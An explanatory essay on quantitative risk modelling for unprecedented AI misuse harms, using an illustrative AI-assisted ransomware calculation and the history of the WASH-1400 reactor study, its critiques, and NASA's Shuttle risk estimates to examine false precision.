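# Numerical estimates of unprecedented AI misuse risks: information or false precision

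## What a risk number says and when its precision is false

Numerical estimates of AI misuse risk put a probability, a yearly frequency or a sum of money on harm that people might do using artificial intelligence (AI), such as breaking into company networks or starting an epidemic. Researchers produce them to help AI developers and governments judge which safeguards a system needs. Some of these harms have never happened, and specialists disagree about whether numerical estimates of those are useful.

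*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of misuse, in which criminal groups with moderate resources use AI to attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An AI system collects the targets' email addresses, writes the malicious code and composes phishing emails, which trick employees into letting the attacker in. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so attacks become more frequent, more of them succeed and the businesses lose more money. This is a narrative scenario, an account of how a harm could come about, with no probabilities attached.

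The same story also works as a calculation. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making such attacks | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 200 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $30 million |

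A quantitative causal model splits a scenario into steps, puts a number on each and combines them into an estimate of overall risk. The left column shows the baseline, which is the risk without AI. The difference between the columns is the uplift, which is the increase AI causes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm done. Here the uplift is $26 million a year, or a factor of 7.5.

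Critics object that nobody has measured the 2%, and that a reader who sees "$30 million" may take it for a finding. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", particularly when people use them to compare unlike dangers or allocate resources. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar doubts from a workshop of 22 experts, and adds that nobody can check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against real cases. Defenders reply that a verbal estimate contains the same guesses in a form that nobody can examine. "More frequent" could mean 10% more or ten times more, so two people can accept the phrase while expecting very different increases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers make it easier to find where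 experts disagree, and that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction of ten times more.

Defenders of numerical estimates have some evidence from foreign policy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that accuracy fell when they rounded the numbers into categories that match common verbal expressions. They could measure accuracy because events later showed whether each forecast was right. Forecasts of an unprecedented harm may have no outcome to be scored against, so the finding applies to them only partly.

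### Frequency, probability and harm

Murray and colleagues define risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, how probable it is that the chain runs to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency in two, which gives the four factors in the table:

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

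The probability of success is usually itself a product of several probabilities. Suppose an employee opens the phishing message in 20% of attempts, the malicious code gets past the company's defences in 20% of those cases, and the company has no usable backup in half of the cases where the code gets through. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2%. Each probability applies only to cases where the earlier steps succeeded. Engineers estimate accident risk in much the same way, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to combine the probabilities of component failures, human errors and outside events. The landmark PRA study is WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor safety.

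The expected value is an average over many years and can conceal very different dangers. A guaranteed loss of 1,000 lives every year has the same expected value as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing a million lives. Analysts therefore often report the probability that damage will exceed some amount, alongside the average or instead of it.

An absolute estimate, such as $30 million a year, gives the size of a risk. A relative estimate ranks two risks or gives the factor by which a risk changes. Rules that set a risk threshold need absolute estimates. The threshold is a level of probability and harm, or of expected harm, above which a risk is judged unacceptable, and only an absolute estimate can show whether a risk exceeds it. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues point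 out that ability is a source of risk, not a measure of it.

When records are missing, the values come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists. Each specialist typically gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

### Precision, accuracy, calibration and resolution

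Precision is how narrow a claim is, and accuracy is how close it is to the truth. "Between 1% and 3% of attempts succeed" is more precise than "between 0.1% and 30%", whether or not it is true. If insurers later count $28 million in losses, an estimate of $30 million was accurate, and the more precise estimate of $3,141,592 was not.

A single probability is harder to score. If an analyst gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong, or her estimate may have been right and an unlikely event occurred. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 events she gives a 10% chance will occur.

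Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose a colleague says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. She is equally well calibrated, but her forecasts also have resolution, which means they separate events that happen from events that don't.

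False precision means stating an estimate more narrowly than the evidence warrants, regardless of the number of decimal places. An analyst who writes "about 2%, certainly no more than 3%" based on a hunch is being falsely precise, even though the numbers are round. If she instead writes "2.13%, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 30%", the extra digits are pointless, but the wide range makes her uncertainty clear.

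### What the printed range leaves out

In its guidance document NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three sources of doubt about a model, which analysts handle very differently.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number inside the model, such as whether 2% or 5% of the ransomware attempts succeed. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model's structure is right. The table treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed, yet businesses that hear of an attack may install better filters, and a model in which defenders learn would give a different answer from the same inputs. The NRC uses the term "model uncertainty" only when several approaches are available and none is clearly more correct. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the model leaves out important ways for the harm to occur. For example, the criminals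 might ignore the small businesses and attack the one payroll company that serves thousands of them. An analyst may know of such a gap and accept it because she lacks the time or a method to address it, or she may never have thought of it.

Analysts routinely express parameter uncertainty as a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. According to the NRC, they do not typically treat model and completeness uncertainty so formally. When analysts are unsure which model is right, they usually pick one, and the NRC then asks whether a credible alternative would change the result. For something the analysis is known to omit, the NRC accepts a separate, deliberately pessimistic calculation. Because no analysis can quantify a failure that nobody has imagined, the NRC relies on safety margins, several layers of defence and monitoring to protect against unknown gaps.

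A "90% range" in a risk study usually means 90% only if the model's structure is right and nothing important is missing. In a mature field with a long operating record, that condition may add little uncertainty. For a new kind of misuse, it may well account for most of the uncertainty, and a reader who overlooks it will think the range is more precise than it is, even if every expert gave honest ranges.

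### Degrees of novelty

"Unprecedented" is a matter of degree. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether anyone can assign a probability to a unique event. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the answer depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar.

Hazards such as floods are at one end, where insurers can compare their models with flood records. There are now records of AI-assisted cyberattacks too, but they are poor. Murray and colleagues chose cybersecurity as their first field partly because AI was already raising the risk there, and they cite research that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. But Jackson and colleagues point out that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. It is also becoming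 harder to observe the baseline of what attackers would have achieved without AI, because they are adopting it in ways that outsiders cannot see.

There is no record of an AI-assisted epidemic with mass casualties, which puts a loose upper limit on how frequent such attacks can have been. If the annual probability were constant, twenty years without an event would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 14% a year. Annual probabilities of 1% and 0.01% would both be consistent with those twenty years, although they differ by a factor of 100. The limit also applies only to past conditions, which will no longer hold if AI changes who can attempt an attack.

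The factors multiplied together in a single estimate also differ in how much precedent they have. Past epidemics provide evidence on how many people a disease can kill, and past attacks provide limited evidence on how many groups have tried to use one as a weapon. There is no historical record of how much an AI system would improve such a group's chances, and experiments can answer only parts of that question. It is therefore more useful to ask which factors lack precedent than whether the whole event does.

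### Four uncertain factors

Suppose the analyst in the ransomware case is very uncertain about all four factors, and gives each a 90% range from a tenth of her central figure to ten times it. Her range for the number of groups is then 5 to 500, and her range for the chance of success is 0.2% to 20%. Suppose also that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each central figure is then as likely to be too high by a factor of 10 as too low by a factor of 10.

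Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and on a base-10 logarithmic scale each factor has an error of 1 in either direction. If the four errors are independent, an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another, and the combined error is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. The analyst then knows the product to within a factor of 10², or 100, either way, which gives a range of $300,000 to $3 billion around the central $30 million. If the errors move together, so that an analyst who is too low on one factor is too low on all of them, the errors don't offset each other. The combined error is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the range widens to a factor of 10,000 either way, from $3,000 to $300 billion. If every pair of errors has a correlation of one half, the factor is roughly 1,450.

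Errors in AI risk models are likely to be correlated. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence and that the assumption "is rarely justified", because an AI system good at writing malicious code will probably also be good at evading detection. An analyst who underrates the system at one step will also underrate it at the next. The NRC faces the same problem with reactor components, and it requires analysts to vary the probabilities of several events together when those probabilities come from the same data. Doing this well for AI is laborious, since a model with ten factors has 45 pairs to consider.

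Correlation between the errors affects the mean more than the range. If the errors are independent, the mean of the product is about $1.5 billion, or 50 times its central value, because a few extreme outcomes dominate it. If the errors move together, the mean rises to about $190 trillion a year, an absurd sum for the extortion of small businesses. Nobody has evidence about the far tail of such a distribution, which even puts the probability of success above 100% about 3 times in 1,000. Many of the NRC's acceptance guidelines use the mean, so correlation can decide whether a plant passes.

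If the businesses adopt a filter that halves the chance of success, the expected damage falls from $30 million to $15 million. If the true figure was $300,000, it falls to $150,000, and if it was $3 billion, it falls to $1.5 billion. Uncertainty about the other factors doesn't change the ratio, so the claim that the filter halves the damage holds even though the absolute estimate is unreliable. Jackson and colleagues similarly observe that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order.

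We can rely on this cancellation only if we have evidence that the filter halves the chance of success, and if the other factors stay the same. Those factors may change, because groups that fail more often may double their attempts or give up. The halving also applies only to the route that the filter blocks. If half of the $30 million came through flaws in the companies' software rather than phishing, total damage would fall only to $22.5 million. Relative estimates therefore avoid much of the parameter uncertainty, but they can still be wrong if the model's structure is wrong or omits routes.

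### A test for information and for false precision

Two questions follow, and a number can do well on one and badly on the other.

A number adds information if it could change a decision or expose an error. Suppose a regulator will not tolerate more than a 1% chance that the ransomware scenario causes over $1 billion of damage in a year. The chance is about 10% if the errors are independent and about 27% if they move together. Both figures exceed the limit, so the regulator can decide despite the estimate's enormous range. If the limit were 20%, the decision would depend on a correlation that nobody has measured, and the estimate would be useful for showing that somebody should measure it. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a model predicts ten times the damage. If yearly loss figures then show no change, the analysts have to revisit their inputs. An estimate can also expose an error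 before any event, when two experts discover that they agree on three factors but differ a hundredfold on the fourth.

An estimate is falsely precise if its stated range is narrower than the evidence allows. This is simple to check when outcomes are known, because 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. Without outcomes, analysts can compare the range with the spread between experts, between models with different structures, and between versions of the same model that treat errors as independent or as linked. If two competent teams publish ranges for the same risk that don't overlap, we can tell without waiting for a catastrophe that at least one range is too narrow.

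## The 1975 reactor safety study WASH-1400

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work. In 1972 the AEC began the study that became WASH-1400, to estimate how often a commercial reactor would suffer a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. At the time, no American power reactor of the usual water-cooled type had had a core melt. Some researchers now cite WASH-1400 as a precedent for estimating AI risks.

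The AEC wanted a probability for severe reactor accidents because it had already published an estimate of their consequences. In 1957, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report known as WASH-740 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC tried to put those figures in context by polling experts, and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some experts refused to give a number because they thought any answer would encourage the belief that the probability could be known.

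In 1964 Congress asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lower the estimated death toll. But reactors had grown, and the estimate rose to perhaps 45,000. The AEC then hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major accident from operating records. Because the records were so short, the contractor could conclude only that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, based partly on judgment, ran from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff considered these numbers useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

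By the early 1970s the AEC had to revisit the matter. Engineers had recognised in 1966 that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment, the sealed building that keeps radioactivity in. The AEC could therefore no longer argue that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside, and had to argue instead that such an accident was too improbable to worry about. Senator Mike Gravel was asking for the unpublished update, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgment to support the AEC's claim that the worst accidents had a probability of one in 100 million.

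Some AEC leaders hoped WASH-1400 would finally discredit WASH-740. Saul Levine, who managed the work, wanted a tool for settling technical disputes. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to direct the study, wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how. Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Commissioner James Ramey added a comparison of nuclear risks with everyday ones. According to Wellock, the comparison became the study's Executive Summary, which later drew some of the harshest criticism.

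### How fault trees and event trees work

Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so it used two kinds of diagram to estimate the probability of one from records of failed pumps, stuck valves and operators' mistakes. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through the safety systems, branching according to whether each one succeeds or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backward to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

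Here is an example with invented figures. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the reactor starts losing its cooling water. Either of two emergency pumps can supply enough water alone, but both draw it through the same valve. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks shut 1 time in 10,000.

In the fault tree for "no emergency water", an AND gate joins the two pumps because both have to fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities at an AND gate, so the probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. An OR gate then joins the pair of pumps and the valve, because either problem is enough to stop the water. Small probabilities at an OR gate are added, which gives 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002, so emergency cooling fails 1 time in 5,000. The event tree uses that result, along with an assumed probability of 1 in 10 that the containment breaks early in a melt.

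| Pipe | Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Works | Not needed | No melt | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Breaks | Fails | Holds at first | Melt, smaller release | about 1 in 5.6 million |
| Breaks | Fails | Breaks early | Melt, large release | 1 in 50 million |

The last two rows together give a rate of one core melt per 5 million reactor-years. Nobody could observe such a low rate directly, but engineers can collect data on pumps and valves.

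The calculation at the AND gate assumes the pumps fail independently. In a common-cause failure, however, one event or mistake disables several components at once. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because a crew maintained both incorrectly. Suppose the second pump fails in 10% of the cases in which the first one does, instead of 1%. Both pumps then fail 1 time in 1,000, emergency cooling fails with probability 0.0011, and the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years. The estimated frequency of core melt is 5.5 times higher than before, although each pump is just as reliable.

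The AEC had seen how large such errors could be. In a dispute that began in 1969, General Electric claimed the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than 1 in 400 trillion. Hanauer called the company's figures "fake probabilities". AEC staff thought shutdown systems failed about 1 time in 1,000, and other experts put the probability of such an accident between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. E. P. Epler, the consultant who had raised the problem, allowed for fires and shared manufacturing defects that could disable every backup at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

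### One in 20,000 and one in five billion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the final version of WASH-1400, put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant 1 chance in 200 each year. The Executive Summary gave no range beside the core-melt figure, but notes under its charts of deaths and property damage listed an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities. Applying the same factor to the core-melt figure would give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

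The operating record could not confirm the estimate. American reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which at 95% confidence rules out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year, or 300 times the estimate. Still, the estimate surprised experts. It was 50 times the one in a million that many of them had assumed, and Wellock writes that it was a revelation even to Rasmussen. The study also found, unexpectedly, that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had preoccupied designers.

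The NRC's press release of October 1975 was more reassuring. Joseph Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the NRC, sent Congress extracts from it. According to the release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and nuclear accidents were about 1,000 times less likely than other accidents causing comparably large property damage. A person living near a plant had one chance in five billion per year of a fatal injury in a reactor accident. In the study's table of everyday risks, the chance of dying in a motor accident was 1 in 4,000.

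Going from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5 billion requires another factor of 250,000. Rasmussen's team got it from a second set of models, which covered how much radioactivity escapes, where the wind takes it, how many people live there and how quickly they leave. The team ran 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The most likely core melt would have killed fewer than one person. The 1 in 5 billion figure therefore included every uncertainty in the core-melt estimate, plus those in the weather, evacuation and health models.

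The figure of one in five billion also seems to cover only part of the harm. The Executive Summary lists 2 expected deaths a year from reactors among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a plant. That is 1 in 7.5 million per person, nearly 700 times higher. Most likely, the lower figure counts only people who die soon after the accident, while the 2 deaths include later cancers. According to a footnote, the charts that compare reactors with dam failures and plane crashes count only early deaths because the team lacked figures on the long-term harm from other accidents. In a separate table, a one-in-a-million accident causes 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades.

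The notes under those charts also, oddly, give a narrower uncertainty range for nuclear accidents that had never happened than for the largest natural and man-made disasters on record. For the nuclear accidents, WASH-1400 says the true probability might be anywhere from a fifth of its estimate to five times it. For the recorded disasters, the range is from a twentieth to five times.

### What the Lewis review found

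The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) noticed the problem with the ranges before publication, when they reviewed the draft. They agreed with its main conclusion that the risk was very low, and even thought its estimate of the core-melt frequency was substantially too high. But they objected that the team had asserted the uncertainty of the risk results without any calculation to support it. They also found that using medians instead of means had led the team to understate the probabilities of accident sequences by a factor of about two.

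The study's treatment of earthquakes was also weak. The draft estimated the chance of a shock stronger than a plant was designed to withstand at 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance that even a shock at the design limit would lead to a core melt at 1% to 10%. Multiplying the two ranges gives 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 per year, and the upper end is a fifth of the study's total core-melt estimate. Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes would not matter much and left them out of the total. The staff called the analysis too shallow to justify that conclusion.

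Complaints continued after publication, and Congressman Morris Udall asked the NRC for an independent review. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that it had understated the error bounds, in general greatly, but could not say by how much.

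The panel gave three main reasons. Many of the failure rates rested on too little data, nobody knew how to quantify common-cause failures properly, and the statistical work was poor. The team had carried uncertainties inconsistently through the calculation and had sometimes invented and used incorrect methods. The panel also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed. It pointed out that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so analysts can only try to show that what they have omitted is small.

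Lewis's panel could not tell whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, because the study had errors in both directions and the panel had no way to weigh them against each other. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates both kinds of error. The fire disabled many backup systems at once, and an estimate that assumes systems fail independently understates the risk of such events. But the operators improvised and brought the reactor under control, and the study didn't account for such improvisation, which pushed its estimate up. The team had also chosen cautious values for many uncertain quantities, as regulators usually do, which pushed the estimate up further.

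In January 1979, Lewis explained on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Rasmussen's team had looked for more precision than its data and statistical tools would permit, which is false precision in the strict sense. Asked whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, Lewis said no, but that people knew less about its safety than they had believed.

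The panel was willing to accept expert probabilities where there was enough technical expertise to make them credible. Lewis and colleagues compared such judgment with betting on horses, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. But bettors see the outcome of every race, and in 1978 nobody had seen a core melt in a commercial water-cooled reactor. In a footnote, panel member Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the true rate was far below the limit set by experience.

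Lewis and colleagues also criticized the Executive Summary as a poor description of the report. It did not show the full consequences of an accident or sufficiently emphasize the uncertainty, and people had misused it in arguments about nuclear power. A better summary would have corrected this problem, but correcting the error bounds would have required changing the analysis itself.

EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, agreed with most of the Lewis review but, unlike that review, thought it could tell the direction of the error. In comparing the two reviews, EPRI estimated that WASH-1400's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. If the same correction applied to the core-melt figure, it would fall from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 240,000. EPRI had an interest in finding that reactors were safer, and its report came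 from Science Applications, a company that had worked on WASH-1400. The report still agreed with the Lewis review that WASH-1400 had overstated its precision, and found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13.

### The statement of January 1979

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement and instructions to its staff. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. It also accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically in regulation or public policy, and said it did not regard the numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.

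The NRC still kept the component parts of the study and expected its staff to use them wherever the data and techniques were good enough. It went on to support "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking", subject to the reservations in the Lewis review. The panel had urged the same thing and recommended a faster pace. Many short accounts leave all of this out, as did the headlines that Bartel quotes from the time. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study.

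The instructions that Hendrie enclosed with the statement distinguish carefully between absolute and relative estimates.

| Type of estimate | As an absolute value | For relative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities of subsystems | Only with adequate data, and with either quantified uncertainty or a deliberately cautious analysis | Staff may rank accident sequences if they are similar enough for thin data not to spoil the comparison |
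| Event probabilities from WASH-1400 | Not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision | Staff may compare designs or requirements if they take account of the Lewis criticisms |
| The model of an accident's consequences | Not for licensing individual sites until analysts have refined and tested it | Staff may use it if it is not the primary basis of the review |

The NRC restricted the use of absolute risk values without banning it. It also let staff keep comparing reactors with other hazards, but only if they showed how wide the uncertainty was and noted how hard it is to have confidence in estimates far below anything that experience can check.

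The pumps and the valve show why it needed those conditions. Suppose the plant's owner can afford either a second valve or a third pump of a different make. If the pumps fail independently, they contribute as much to the risk as the valve does, and either purchase roughly halves it. If the pumps share a common cause of failure, they account for ten-elevenths of the risk, so the valve cuts the total by only 9%, while the new pump could cut it by about 90%. Uncertainty about how often the pipe breaks cancels out of this comparison, but uncertainty about common causes, one of the weaknesses the Lewis panel had identified, does not.

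It is less clear how much harm the study's numbers had done in the meantime. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC staff lawyer and not the panel's chairman, circulated an internal survey of how the agency had used WASH-1400 in licensing. The staff found many mentions of the study but only three uses they needed to reconsider. In one, they had used the estimated core-melt probability as a benchmark for a safety goal on failed shutdowns. They also admitted that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly qualified the uncertainties, and that some people blamed the study for faulty decisions. Because the survey covered documents, it could not show how much a reassuring number had influenced what the staff thought was worth investigating.

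Those who discussed the statement on the same television programme disagreed about what it meant. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the uncertainties were so large that nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe. Udall thought Rasmussen had tried to quantify the unquantifiable. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement and was going to use the techniques more effectively. Taylor was partly right about the text of the statement, but the statement discouraged the people who had to apply it. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock for the NRC, quotes a former official who recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

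### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In Bartel's account, the backup pumps delivered no water and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water drained through the valve. The operators misread the situation and switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

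Wellock writes that WASH-1400 had foreseen the small losses of coolant and operator errors that combined in this accident. His claim has support from before the accident. In September 1978, six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues noted that the study had identified routine disturbances, small losses of coolant and human errors as important contributors to the risk. They complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this.

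The study had foreseen only the general kind of accident, though. Rasmussen's team had analysed two other plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and "small leaks and human error" covers many possible sequences. The idea also didn't require probabilities. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's standard list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could turn serious. The calculation added a ranking, which showed that these mishaps mattered more than the large pipe breaks that regulators were focusing on. That relative result could have changed decisions, and in one case a ranking did. The largest contributor to core melts at the study's pressurised-water plant was a problem with a check valve, and by 1978 the industry had dealt with it in the reactors concerned.

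The accident is a poor test of the absolute estimate because it is only one event. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one core melt was 2% at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 0.04% at the old rate of one in a million, and about 0.17% at EPRI's rate. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the old rate and weaker evidence against EPRI's claim that the study was too pessimistic. But it fits a rate ten times the study's estimate even better, since at 1 in 2,000 the chance would have been 18%. The longer record through Fukushima in 2011 is a better test.

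Robert Budnitz, who had sat on the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. The panel's main criticisms are compatible with his view of the frequencies, because they concerned the study's precision, not its accuracy. His claim about accident sequences is harder to accept, because Bartel's list of the panel's criticisms includes poor treatment of earthquakes and fires, and an analysis that covered only reactors running at full power.

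### How the method returned

After Three Mile Island, the official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC's research office began the work it had planned in response to the Lewis review. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed methods for earthquakes, and Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error. German engineers studied their Biblis plant and got results similar to those of WASH-1400, but they also used similar techniques, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important for licensing reviews, new designs and research priorities. But regulators acted slowly on what they learned. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, and the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988.

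In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which brought absolute numbers back into its policy. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC set a similar 0.1% limit for cancer deaths. WASH-1400's table lists the yearly risk of death from all accidents as 1 in 1,600, so the limit for prompt deaths would be about 1 in 1.6 million. That is roughly 3,000 times the estimate of 1 in 5 billion. An estimate that low could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still show that a plant met this goal, so it could be useful for that decision even if it was too uncertain for a press release.

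The NRC then replaced WASH-1400 with NUREG-1150, published in final form in 1990. The new study examined five plants instead of two and used panels of experts to produce probability distributions for the most uncertain quantities. The NRC expected the results to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents, so in June 1989 it set up a special committee of American and foreign experts to review the study. Ten years earlier, it had conceded that the peer review of WASH-1400 was inadequate.

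In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC extended its use of PRA to all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data would support it, as a complement to its traditional engineering rules and layers of defence. In 1998 it issued guidance for plant owners who want to use risk estimates to justify a change to their licence. The NRC considers how much the change would add to the estimated frequency of core damage, and checks that the plant keeps enough safety margin and backup protection in case the estimate is wrong.

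## The Space Shuttle, Fukushima and later critiques of quantitative risk analysis

While the NRC was returning to probabilistic risk assessment, NASA still avoided it. *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an investigation in IEEE Spectrum magazine, traces this aversion to the Apollo programme of the 1960s. General Electric had estimated the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. Haggai Cohen, a former NASA deputy chief engineer, recalled that the agency's Administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo crews later landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the odds of doing at least that well would be about 1 in 10 million, so either engineers greatly improved the spacecraft after the study or the estimate was far too pessimistic.

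NASA chose to rank possible failures by how bad their consequences would be, without estimating how often the failures would happen. Because it didn't believe in numerical risk assessment, it didn't collect the test and flight data that such an assessment needs. The missing data then became another reason not to attempt one.

On 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through a joint in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's two solid-fuel boosters, and all seven astronauts died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to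 lose only one.

### Where the two Shuttle estimates came from

Past launches supported the higher figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, since many of the failures came from design errors that show up in the first few flights. He wrote that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because a Shuttle had two boosters, a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster still meant a booster failure on about 1 in 50 flights.

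The managers' figure came from a worksheet for a safety review, which the government required before any launch of nuclear material. NASA planned to use a Shuttle to launch Galileo, a spacecraft that carried plutonium. Staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center assigned a probability level to each type of failure. They gave level 2 to a fracture in a booster's case or joints, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, and a separate table translated level 2 into 1 in 100,000 and the word "remote". Five weeks after the accident, a congressional committee asked NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, how the agency had arrived at such numbers. He said they came from engineering judgment about the design, because NASA didn't think it had a statistical database. He also called 1 in 100,000 "our design objective", so the same number was used as both a goal and an estimate.

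NASA did have statistics on other solid-fuel rockets. According to IEEE Spectrum, the contractor J. H. Wiggins had reported between 1979 and 1982 that these rockets failed catastrophically at rates from 1 in 59 to 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided that the estimate should be lower for newer motors, and chose 1 in 1,000 per booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne, complained that Wiggins had disregarded the data and assigned the risk levels arbitrarily, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. Teledyne estimated from the record that the risk was about 1 in 100 per booster.

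All 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last one had returned safely, but at 95% confidence that record ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. The damage on those flights was more informative. Gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, although the designers had not expected any erosion. In one case the gas had eaten through a third of the ring's radius, and because a test ring failed only when cut through a full radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to claiming that a bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be because a beam cracked only a third of the way through under a normal load, when the crack actually shows that the design has failed.

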